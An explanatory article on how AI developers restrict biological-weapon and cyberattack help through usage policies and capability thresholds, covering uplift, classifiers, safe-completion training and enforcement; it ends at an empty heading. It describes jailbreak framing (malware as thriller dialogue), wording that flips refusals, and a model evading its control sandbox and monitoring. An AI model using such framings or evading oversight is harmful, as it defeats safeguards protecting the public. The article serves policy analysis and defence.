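# Biological and cyber misuse in AI usage policies and capability thresholds

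## Two sets of rules for the same dangers

Companies that develop large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, restrict help with biological weapons and cyberattacks in two kinds of document. A usage policy is a set of contractual rules on what customers may not do with a model. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published plan for managing catastrophic risk from its most capable models. A request for help with growing a pathogen or breaking into a hospital's network falls under both. The developer applies its usage policy by judging whether a given request or customer's conduct is harmful, and its framework by judging how much the model adds to what attackers could do without it, across everyone who can use the model.

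Usage policies and capability thresholds can lead to different decisions about the same request. A customer who asks for ransomware breaks the usage policy even if the model is too weak to write ransomware that runs. A graduate student who asks how a virus attaches to human cells breaks no rule, but a developer may block the question because its newest model could give a malicious user much more help from there.

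### What the terms mean

Many developers call a usage policy an acceptable use policy. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers and found the rules in terms of service, model licences and standalone documents. Users accept them by contract, which makes the rules binding. For example, the *Usage Policy* of Anthropic, which makes Claude, forbids altering a biological agent so that it spreads more easily. The policy applies to anyone who submits input to Anthropic's products, including app users, businesses that build on the model, and those businesses' customers.

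A frontier safety framework binds the developer. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A company following such a framework might test a new model on virology problems before release and use the results to decide which protections to add. The decision depends on a capability threshold, a described level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the ability to give people with only basic technical training significant help with chemical or biological weapons.

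Uplift is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with a stated baseline. The baseline is the tools and knowledge the person is assumed to have without the model. Suppose that 2 in 100 novices with a search engine could complete a difficult laboratory procedure, and 6 in 100 could do it if they also had the model. The uplift is four percentage points, or a tripling of the success rate. If the comparison group had last year's model instead of a search engine, the uplift might vanish. The choice of baseline can therefore change the result greatly, and developers do not agree on it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reproduces framework text from developers in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In that text, OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. For its threshold on new kinds of biological weapon,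 Anthropic suggests using a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline.

Much of the knowledge at issue is dual use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. For example, a web server's owner can use code that demonstrates a flaw to check that a repair works, but an intruder can use the same code to break in.

Developers have two main ways to stop a request in real time. A refusal is the model's trained decision not to help, as when it declines to write ransomware. A safety classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those in a defined category. It might stop an answer partway through if the text starts to give instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen. On the web page for its framework, Anthropic (2026) describes a classifier of this kind, which updates its score with each fragment of text the model produces.

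A classifier can stop a request that the model would have answered and that no rule forbids. Anthropic says in its Usage Policy that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". Under its verified access programme, the company also loosens the safeguards for certain biological and cybersecurity work after checking who the users are and what they do.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards, for instance by presenting a request for malware as dialogue in a thriller. Most jailbreaks work for one request or a few. Developers worry far more about universal jailbreaks, which work for a whole class of harmful tasks.

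### Why biology and computer security fall under both

Besides weapons and hacking, Anthropic's usage policy covers many other uses, including harassment, fraud, fake reviews, election disinformation, plagiarism and erotic chat. Almost none of these appears in the company's framework, which Anthropic reserves for catastrophic risks, roughly those that threaten human existence or could destabilise global systems. It leaves other concerns to the usage policy and to its research on societal impacts. Other developers limit their frameworks in a similar way. METR compared twelve frameworks in December 2025 and found that the three most common threats in them were biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research.

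One reason is the size of the possible damage. Fraud and harassment ruin lives, but they harm victims one at a time, so a developer that sees the first cases can tighten its rules before many more people are hurt. A developer would not have that chance with an engineered pandemic. Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons is meant for events at least as bad as COVID-19. An attack on a power grid or a hospital system is smaller than that, but it can also hurt many people before anyone adjusts a safeguard.

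The other reason is that a model could give people the skill they lack to attempt a biological or cyber attack. Writing an abusive message takes no expertise, so a model that writes one adds little to what the abuser could already do, though it is still wrong to help. Making a biological weapon takes laboratory knowledge that few people have, and Anthropic treats scarce human expertise as the main barrier to new weapons of this type. Finding an unknown flaw in widely used software and building a working attack on it has also required specialists.

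Taken together, these two reasons mean that the harm a model adds is roughly the number of people who would try, times the rise in their chance of success, times the damage a success would do. Many people would try harassment, but a model barely raises their chance of success. For biological weapons, very few people would try, but the damage would be so great that even a small rise in their chance of success matters. Cyberattacks lie somewhere between, with many attackers, some already skilled, and damage that ranges from a nuisance to a regional emergency.

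The evidence for the two dangers also differs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, cites security analyses by AI companies which indicate that criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyber operations. The evidence it reports on biology is weaker. In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop weapons. Developers can therefore study actual misuse in cyberattacks, but for biological weapons they mostly have to rely on tests.

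Developers do not all divide risks between the two documents in the same way. METR found that the framework of Cohere, a Canadian developer, covers child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, and that Google DeepMind's covers harmful manipulation. The table of thresholds in Anthropic's version 3.4 has two rows for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI systems and one for automated research, but none for cyberattacks. (Anthropic keeps separate documents for its legal obligations.) The company still tests for cyber uplift. Its *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes checking models against the usage policy on topics such as self-harm and child exploitation. For cyber harm and weapons of mass destruction, Anthropic works with government and industry partners to measure how much the model adds to an attacker's abilities. It is therefore safer to say that developers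 assess uplift for both dangers than that every framework has a threshold for each.

### Where the two documents came from

Usage policies are decades older than capability thresholds. Klyman traces them to the rules that libraries, schools and employers set for shared computers, and to the terms of websites, social media platforms and cloud services. The closest precedent he finds is for 3D printers: public libraries that lend them out forbid patrons to print untraceable guns. Like usage policies for AI models, this rule restricts what the machine makes, while rules for older services mostly concerned what a user put in.

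The policies Klyman collected in April 2024 still showed the influence of content moderation. Of the 127 distinct prohibitions he counted, those on disinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 of the 30 policies, and those on weapons in 7. The weapons figure is probably too low, since he counted a prohibition under a heading only when the wording was nearly identical, and a general ban on illegal activity would cover most weapons work anyway. Even so, the counts are a fair guide to developers' concerns when they drafted the policies, which came from what had gone wrong on social media. Enforcement also resembled content moderation, relying chiefly on limits on use and account bans, though developers could also train the model to decline requests.

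Twelve of the 30 developers Klyman studied released their models' weights, the numerical parameters that make a model work, for anyone to download. They also set usage restrictions, often in the licence. But once a user runs a model on their own machine, the developer can't monitor the traffic or suspend an account, so it has to rely on the user's good faith or sue.

More recently, usage policies have begun to change in response to what models can do. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) attributes changes in the company's rules on cybersecurity and AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) to the growing capabilities of its products.

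Frontier safety frameworks have a much shorter history. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one in September of that year. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, that version defined capability levels and the protections each required, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the protections in place in time. The current version is looser. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it declines to follow alone.

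In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind, and four more joined later. Most were slow to publish. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version. Its list of dates shows that seven developers published for the first time between 3 and 17 February 2025, around the time of the next summit, in Paris. These releases explain the finding in the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) that the number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025.

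The number has not changed. As of September 2026, Zhu counts twelve developers with a published framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six companies that made the Seoul promise but had not published a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve published frameworks, all but those of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA.

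Developers' frameworks for capability thresholds began as voluntary promises and now have some legal backing. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). It requires large developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and describe the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk. Developers that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must keep a framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office. Legal duties concerning usage policies have been lighter in the West. When Klyman wrote in 2024, the EU's AI Act required developers to disclose their usage policies but not to enforce them, while China already required providers to act against illegal use.

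### Who writes, enforces and reviews them

Anthropic has described its arrangements in more detail than most. Its Safeguards team, which includes policy specialists, engineers and misuse investigators, writes and enforces the usage policy. Outside experts help find weak points by testing the models with difficult prompts. When the team suspects a violation, it can warn the customer, slow or limit their use, or suspend or close the account. Anthropic also reserves the right to agree on different restrictions with government customers.

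The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the framework, propose changes to the framework. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also receives regular briefings on the company's risk assessments. Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which its own specialists draft and the same two officers approve. If the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other companies' models pose similar dangers anyway, the board and the trust must also approve the report. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its judgements were sound. Outside review of a Risk Report's reasoning is required only if the trust asks for it, or if the report covers models that have crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version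 omits important information.

Other companies have given less detail. OpenAI bases its thresholds on descriptions of possible attacks, which an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves. Klyman found that developers alone decide what use is acceptable under their usage policies and rarely disclose how they enforce those policies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an outside assessment of AI companies, similarly found that the fuller frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published sometimes lacked independent audits and a clear statement of who decides.

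Outsiders also have trouble following revisions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive framework versions and found that three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. In 64% of cases, the developer's account of the revision did not tell readers that the particular commitment had changed and in which direction. The figure fell to 30% under a more lenient standard for what counts as announcing a change. These percentages are less certain than they look because language models did both the initial coding and the checks on it, with Zhu settling doubtful cases.

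### Four positions

On one view, developers should judge the request, because customers can read and follow a rule about conduct, and because helping someone build a weapon is wrong even when the help adds little to what they could find in a library.

The rival view is that developers should base safeguards on what the model can do. On this view, answering a request does damage only if the answer lets someone do what they otherwise could not. Blocking textbook information therefore burdens biologists and security engineers without protecting anyone, while a model that can replace an expert needs strong safeguards whatever usage terms its customers have accepted.

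Defenders of the present arrangement regard the usage policy and the framework as one system, so they see no need to choose between them. In their view, the policy defines what customers may never do, and the framework sets how much effort and inconvenience the developer should accept to prevent it as models improve.

Critics answer that the two standards are inconsistent, because a developer can block a harmless question on the grounds that its model might add to what the user could already do, then play down a successful jailbreak by saying the model added nothing.

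These positions differ on several questions. The first is whether harm is visible in a single request. If an attacker can split a forbidden project into questions that each look innocent, judging requests one at a time will miss the people of most concern. The second is whether measured uplift supports the lines developers have drawn in both biology and computer security. The third is who loses out when safeguards block harmless requests (false positives), and whether verified access makes up for that loss. The last is whether developers should measure a safeguard failure by the rule the user broke or by what the user gained.

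## The case for judging each request

Usage policies rest on the ordinary idea that harm comes from how a person uses a tool, and that person is responsible for it. Anthropic writes that its policy concerns how customers use its products and does not exclude any industry as such. An arms manufacturer may therefore use Claude to run its payroll, but a schoolteacher may not ask it for help making a nerve agent. OpenAI, in its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, also assumes the best of its users and holds them accountable for inappropriate use.

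Rules of this kind apply to every model, however weak. Anthropic's suggested baseline for new biological weapons is the best models of 2023, so the help those models gave counts as background. Yet Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* already forbade customers in September 2023 to use Claude to design weapons or help distribute them. The baseline and the policy are consistent if usage rules are meant to govern conduct.

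A developer can also apply such a rule from the day it releases a model, before anyone has measured how much the model would help an attacker, and the rule still holds if that measurement is wrong. Customers can read the rule before they use the model. In principle, the rule does not restrict a biologist who has done nothing wrong just because other people are dangerous.

The developer seldom knows who is asking or why, and has only the text of the conversation to judge from. It therefore matters a lot which fact decides the outcome under each rule.

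### What the clauses turn on

The clauses now in force at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google depend on four different facts. The table groups the main clauses by these facts, though some could fit in two rows. Google's clauses come from its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024).

| Deciding fact | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| The act itself | Anthropic: altering, designing or testing an agent to change how deadly, contagious or detectable it is | Anthropic: creating malware, mounting denial-of-service attacks, disrupting critical infrastructure |
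| The user's purpose | Anthropic and OpenAI: developing, acquiring or using a biological weapon | OpenAI: "malicious or abusive" cyber activity |
| The system owner's permission | None | Anthropic: finding or exploiting flaws, bypassing security controls; OpenAI: breaching "another's" system |
| The content produced | Google: content that facilitates terrorism, or instructions for making illegal substances | Google: content that facilitates phishing or malware |

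Anthropic's rules on computer security depend largely on whether the user has permission. Six of the eight clauses mention authorisation. The other two, on malware and on denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service with traffic until it fails), do not, but a closing paragraph exempts research, testing and tool development on systems the user owns or has permission to test. It also exempts work within an authorised bug bounty programme, in which a company invites outsiders to look for flaws. A hospital's security staff may therefore ask Claude to look for holes in the hospital's network, while a stranger who types the same words may not, because only the staff have permission, and that fact lies outside the conversation.

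A server's owner can agree to an attack on it because the owner bears the damage, but nobody can give that permission on behalf of everyone an engineered virus might infect. This may be why Anthropic bans certain changes to biological and chemical agents whatever the user's reason. The ban covers work to "adjust or optimize" an agent's virulence, which, read literally, includes weakening a virus to make a live vaccine. Anthropic presumably does not want to stop vaccine work, and it offers verified life scientists adjusted safeguards, but the clause contains no exemption like the one for security testing.

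OpenAI's policy is much briefer. One line forbids developing, procuring or using weapons, including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive ones, and another forbids destroying or breaching someone else's system. Neither line specifies what a security tester may do. Instead, OpenAI reserves the right to grant exceptions to particular partners case by case, after considering the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards around it.

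Google's policy does not name biological weapons. A request for help with one would fall under its bans on content that facilitates terrorism, violence or illegal activity. The wording dates from December 2024, when Google described the revision in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* as a simplification that added no new policies. One advantage of a rule about content is that a machine can apply it using only the text. But Google also allows exceptions for educational, scientific or artistic reasons, and where the benefit to the public outweighs the harm, so a reviewer still ends up asking about purpose.

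### How Anthropic's wording grew

Anthropic has moved its rules on hacking within its usage policy twice. In 2023 they were under abusive or fraudulent content, next to the ban on spam. In the June 2024 version, Anthropic put them under privacy and identity, in the same list as impersonating a human. That version also gave critical infrastructure its own section, covering power grids, water treatment and air traffic control.

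Anthropic's usage policy did not have a separate section on attacks on computers and networks until September 2025. Anthropic attributed the change to its new products, including a coding agent and a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, and to the malware and large-scale abuse that such tools could enable. It had described real misuse of Claude in a threat report that March. The company also said it would continue to support searching for vulnerabilities with the system owner's consent.

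The weapons clause in Anthropic's June 2024 policy forbade customers to produce, modify or design weapons, explosives, dangerous materials or other systems designed to cause harm to human life. This surely covered biological weapons, but the policy did not mention them. The September 2025 clause, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, names nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons. It also bans changes that would help such a weapon escape detection or defeat medical defences. Tech Edition's *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns* reported the new wording as a stricter rule. It changed little for someone planning an attack, since the old clause already covered them.

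The November 2026 version made a larger change. The 2025 wording treated modifying an agent as a way of making a weapon. Anthropic now has a separate clause on modification that applies even when no weapon is involved, and it has added lethality, transmissibility, virulence and environmental persistence to the list of traits. A university virologist who wanted to see which mutations let a virus spread through the air could have argued under the 2025 wording that nobody was building a weapon, but that argument no longer works.

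ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, which gives 12 November 2026 as the effective date, records that Anthropic also expanded its sanctions against customers to include warnings and limits on access. Warnings had been in the 2023 policy but were gone by June 2024. Anthropic also now says it may act if it suspects that a customer may have violated the policy, whereas in June 2024 it wrote that it might act if it learned of a violation.

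### From a rule to a ban

Developers start enforcing their usage policies before customers use a model. According to Anthropic, the staff who write its usage policy work with the teams that fine-tune Claude (train it further towards the behaviour they want), so that it learns to recognise and decline requests for things like ransomware. Some developers intervene earlier, when they choose the training data. Klyman notes that OpenAI reduced the amount of some material that violated its policies, such as erotica, in the text it used to train GPT-4. Before release, Anthropic tests a new model with blatant violations, ambiguous cases and long conversations. Other Claude models grade the answers, and people review the results as a check.

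If the trained refusal fails, a classifier may still catch the request or the answer. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude models and runs several at once, each designed to detect a particular kind of harm. When a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce malware, the system can add instructions to the model's prompt that redirect the reply. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the reply altogether.

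OpenAI has a comparable arrangement for its GPT-5.6 models. According to a summary by the security company NeuralTrust, a fast classifier first flags any conversation that touches on biology or cyberattacks, and a second model then reasons about whether the content is dangerous. On two of the models, other classifiers read the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it writes. If these classifiers detect signs that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to resume.

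After a conversation ends, Anthropic looks for harmful cyber use by summarising individual exchanges and then analysing the summaries for each account, which can expose conduct that looks innocent when each request is viewed alone. Its investigators also compare an account's activity with normal patterns and watch the forums where attackers talk. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page that accompanies the rules, likewise describes a mix of automated detection and human review.

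Account sanctions come last, and Anthropic's range from a warning to a ban. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that the company revokes access when it detects people using its tools to plan violence. In its usage policy, OpenAI also invites customers to appeal mistakes.

OpenAI once did more of this work in advance. Until October 2022, according to its policy's change log, developers had to wait for the company to approve their applications. Two weeks after that rule ended, in November, OpenAI also stopped requiring developers to register their applications and relied on automated and manual monitoring. It had moved from judging products before launch to judging conduct as it happened. The company probably could not have vetted every use of ChatGPT, which it released that same month.

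Klyman found that strict enforcement can keep out researchers as well as abusers, a drawback that defenders of this kind of enforcement tend to overlook. OpenAI forbids "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic forbids jailbreaking without its prior authorisation. An outsider who wants to test whether the weapons rule holds in practice must therefore ask the company first or break a different rule.

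### Judging the answer instead of the question

Training a model to refuse makes its behaviour depend on how the request sounds. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave o3, an OpenAI model trained in this way, two versions of a question about the electrical circuit for setting off a pyrotechnic charge. Both versions asked for the same figures, but o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that opened by asking how to light the charge from a distance.

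The researchers, all at OpenAI, proposed judging the answer instead. They changed the company's policy on illicit behaviour to test for "meaningful facilitation", which means asking whether a reply would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. Under this test, the model can give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not detailed instructions or help with troubleshooting. Intent still matters. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the model refuses to provide even information it would give anyone else.

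Training then has two stages. In the first, the model sees examples of reasoning about the written policy followed by one of three kinds of reply: a full answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, or a refusal that offers alternatives. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones. Yuan and colleagues give each answer a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and multiply them:

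*r* = *h* × *s*

Suppose a user asks about handling a dangerous pathogen (the scores here are invented). A complete protocol might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal is safe but barely helpful, and might earn 0.1. A general explanation that leaves out the working details might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. Over many such comparisons, the model learns to give the third kind of answer. Pointing the user to a safe alternative also counts as helpful, so the model can earn some reward even when it must decline.

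OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each. It compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which was trained with the method but differed from o3 in many other ways. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. OpenAI also compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training. In that comparison, the method made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety much the same on other prompts. It also raised helpfulness on malicious prompts by more than a point on a four-point scale, mostly through cautions and safe alternatives.

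A separate test used 620 prompts on biological risk, some of them harmless questions that looked dangerous. In the controlled pair, safety did not change and helpfulness rose about half a point. The production models differed more. Of the answers graders marked unsafe, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Most of these scores came from other AI models applying OpenAI's own policy, so Yuan and colleagues also hired people to compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without showing them the policy. The reviewers rated 90% of the controlled model's answers safe, against 87% for its refusal-trained counterpart. They found the controlled model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The reviewers were experienced in general knowledge work, which is not the expertise needed to judge whether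 a paragraph of virology would help someone make a weapon. The controlled pair best supports the finding that the method makes answers more helpful at roughly equal safety. The larger safety gains come from comparing two quite different models, and the newer one might have been safer even without the method.

OpenAI adopted the method across the GPT-5 family, according to its *GPT-5 System Card*, and has since built on it. OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, that the model is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at answering unsafe requests safely and avoiding needless refusals. OpenAI also trained Astra to become more cautious, across a wider range of dual-use topics, with users it has flagged as potentially high risk. This makes the user part of the judgement again, so two people who send the same question can get different answers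 because of what OpenAI believes about them.

Outside tests have found worse results. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) wrote 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task, and gave them to 20 models from several developers. They also reworded the ambiguous prompts to see whether the answers stayed safe. On average, models gave only safe answers to just 53% of the sets of rewordings and only unsafe answers to 21%. In the remaining 25%, safety depended on the phrasing, a problem OpenAI had set out to fix.

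In their study, graders marked 58% of high-level answers to ambiguous prompts as unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. High-level answers are the middle option in OpenAI's scheme, and an explanation without instructions can still reveal a mechanism or a weak point. When models first turned the request into a safer task and then answered that task concretely, 19% of answers were unsafe. These rates suggest that leaving out the steps is a poor test of safety. They do not prove that high-level answers are worse than direct ones, since models may give high-level answers mostly to the riskiest prompts.

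GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model with safe-completion training, had the highest average score for answers that were both safe and helpful. Even after supplying unsafe detail, it could often identify a more suitable reply. When shown the prompt again and asked what kind of reply would be suitable, it tended to choose a limited answer or a refusal. Dangerous substances, a category that includes biological agents, were among the topics where models least often stayed safe across all three versions of a task. Uppaal and colleagues used synthetic prompts and an AI grader. On the ambiguous prompts, the grader's harm ratings were further from the human average than a typical human rater's, so small differences between models' scores are weak evidence that one is better.

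Safe completion has been slow to spread to models that read images as well as text. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) found the highest rates in the GPT-5 family, where the average was only 7.9%. Some researchers would rather improve refusals than replace them. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the model while it runs so that its refusals include an explanation and a constructive alternative, without changing which requests it refuses.

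### How hard must the developer try?

The case for judging requests has a gap, because a usage rule limits what customers may do but doesn't set how well the developer must stop them from breaking it. OpenAI lists weapons development and real-money gambling among the same prohibited uses. Anthropic threatens the same sanctions for building a biological weapon as for posting fake reviews, and says only that it "may" impose them. A company whose safeguards stop half of all requests for help with a pathogen could have the same usage policy as one whose safeguards stop 999 in 1,000. Neither would be in breach, because only a customer can break a usage policy.

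Defenders can reply that a developer is free to write severity into its rules and training. Anthropic does so for one offence. When it detects child sexual abuse material, it "will report" it to the authorities, a firmer promise than it makes about weapons. Internally, Anthropic's staff also consider how likely a misuse is and how many people it would affect when they draft rules and decide on enforcement. In OpenAI's safe-completion training, a grave violation reduces the safety score to zero, while a borderline one only lowers it.

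The reply is right about ranking, since a developer can make its model more careful about anthrax than about shoplifting. But the formula of Yuan and colleagues also lets helpfulness make up for a small violation. An answer rated 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety scores 0.72, more than the 0.6 of the fully safe general explanation in the example above. Whether that trade is acceptable depends on what the extra detail would let someone do. The test of meaningful facilitation raises the same difficulty. Judging whether an answer materially lowers a barrier requires knowing how high the barrier was without it, and the paper's account of the policy sets no baseline.

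A severity score also doesn't determine what failure rate is tolerable. The human reviewers rated about one in ten of GPT-5 Thinking's answers on illicit topics unsafe. That rate might be acceptable for shoplifting, but for pathogens it depends on how much the unsafe answers would help and how many people would try to exploit them, and neither can be judged from a single request. OpenAI seems to accept this in practice. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* describes the aim of the company's cyber safeguards as making malicious use harder "at scale" while leaving room for everyday security work, which is a goal for the whole population of users. OpenAI's usage policy even tells customers that capable models need safeguards proportionate to their risks before deployment. But it does so to justify a ban on training rival models with OpenAI's outputs, and in that passage it sets no standard for enforcing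 the company's own rule on weapons.

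## The case for judging what the model can do

Supporters of capability thresholds judge safeguards by how much they lower the chance of a catastrophe across all of a model's users. A developer can therefore tolerate some bad requests getting through if the people making them gain little, but it may need strict safeguards even if almost all of the model's users are honest.

Anthropic reasoned this way in May 2025, when it added protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to a new model. It designed them to stop the model from giving extended help with a whole weapons project beyond what people could already do without a language model. It did not try to block single facts that are easy to find elsewhere, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin, and it aimed to limit only universal jailbreaks. Someone who asks for the formula in order to make sarin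 breaks the usage policy, but the answer hardly changes that person's chances of making it.

The same month, Anthropic stopped requiring its security measures to withstand sophisticated insiders. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the danger from known weapons comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft of the model. Few employees could steal the model, so the company judged that they did not significantly affect the risk.

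OpenAI uses similar reasoning to decide which dangers need thresholds. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a plausible route from AI to severe harm, which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must also be out of reach with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Most of what usage policies forbid fails this test, since people could already commit fraud and harassment with the tools available in 2021. For dangers that pass, OpenAI accepts that it may need safeguards against harms that have never happened.

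### A worked example

The numbers below are purely illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. The expected harm a model adds in a year is

*H* = *N* × *m* × *Δp* × *D*

where *N* is the number of users, *m* is the share who would seriously try to carry out an attack, *Δp* is the rise in each attacker's chance of success, and *D* is the damage from one success.

Suppose a model has 100 million users and one in ten million of them, or ten people, would try to build a biological weapon. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success without the model and a 6 in 1,000 chance with it. A successful attack would kill 100,000 people.

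100,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 × 0.005 × 100,000 = 5,000

The model therefore adds 5,000 expected deaths a year. In most years nobody would die, because the ten plotters together would cause about one extra attack every 20 years.

Almost all of the model's traffic would still be innocent. If each user sends 1,000 requests a year, the model handles 100 billion. If each plotter sends 500 requests about the weapon, 5,000 requests are harmful, or one in 20 million. Even if reviewers looked only at biology requests, and these made up 1% of the traffic, they would have to read about 200,000 to find a harmful one.

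A developer can use the same sum to work out how strong its safeguards need to be. If it will accept no more than 50 expected deaths a year, it must keep 99% of plotters from getting useful help. If its next model raises each plotter's chance of success by five percentage points instead of half a point, expected deaths without safeguards rise to 50,000 a year, and the developer must stop 99.9% of plotters. These percentages assume that each plotter has to get past the safeguards separately, but a universal jailbreak posted online could let all ten through at once.

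Cyberattacks involve more people and smaller losses. Suppose one user in 10,000 is a criminal hacker, the model raises the chance that an intrusion succeeds by two percentage points, and each success costs the victim $1 million. If each of the 10,000 hackers attempts one intrusion a year, the model adds $200 million in damage, far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. But if the model can run attacks by itself, so that each hacker attempts 1,000 a year, it adds at least $200 billion. A developer that reasons this way will worry more about the model automating attacks than about it giving hackers advice.

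Some users are malicious. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyber operations and biological misuse. But Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they can't be used to estimate what share of users is dangerous.

The answer also varies enormously with the inputs. With one plotter, a rise of 0.05 percentage points in the chance of success and 10,000 deaths per attack, the model adds 5 expected deaths a year. With 100 plotters, a rise of five points and a million deaths per attack, it adds 5 million. Uplift studies can narrow down only the rise in the chance of success, and even that is difficult. Supporters of thresholds can reply that a developer doesn't need the exact total. The developer can describe an ability that would make the total alarming on most reasonable assumptions,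 and strengthen its safeguards when it can no longer rule out that a model has that ability.

### Where three companies draw their lines

OpenAI sets two capability levels for each danger. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High capability as the level that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as the level that could open unprecedented ones. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The table lists its misuse levels, from the September 2025 version of its framework, beside those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

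| Threshold | Assumed attacker | Task | Damage | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining a chemical or biological weapon, and deploying it | Serious potential for catastrophe | Classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, bug bounties, security controls |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes | Designing and deploying a new agent without a world-leading specialist | As bad as COVID-19 or worse | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses; advice to policymakers |
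| OpenAI, biology, High | Novices with basic relevant training | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | More frequent terrorist attacks | Misuse safeguards before release; security controls |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical | An expert, or no human at all | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or producing a regulated or new one without human help | Millions of deaths | Halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
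| OpenAI, cyber, High | Not specified | Automating whole operations against reasonably protected targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Many more attacks of existing kinds | Safeguards against misuse and against the model's own misbehaviour; security controls |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | A single actor who may supply only a broad goal | Exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or carrying out new kinds of attack | Catastrophe through military, industrial or OpenAI systems | Halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
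| Google DeepMind, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Actors with low to medium resources | Attacks in Google's reference scenarios | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | A case that Google has reduced the risk enough, before general release; tighter security |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Not specified | High-impact cyberattacks | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | The same |

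Google's wording comes closest to the sum above because it refers directly to expected harm. It also leaves the most to judgement, since it doesn't specify how much added harm is severe. With Anthropic's wording, a reader can at least picture what the science graduate would have to do.

Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI and Google do, but neither specifies how skilled the attacker is, which makes sense if the model mainly lets existing criminals do far more. OpenAI also worries that a model that can break into protected systems might get around the closed environments and monitoring used to control it, and that the company could then lose its ability to track every other risk. It therefore requires safeguards against misbehaviour by the model before employees use it on a large scale.

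### Known and novel weapons

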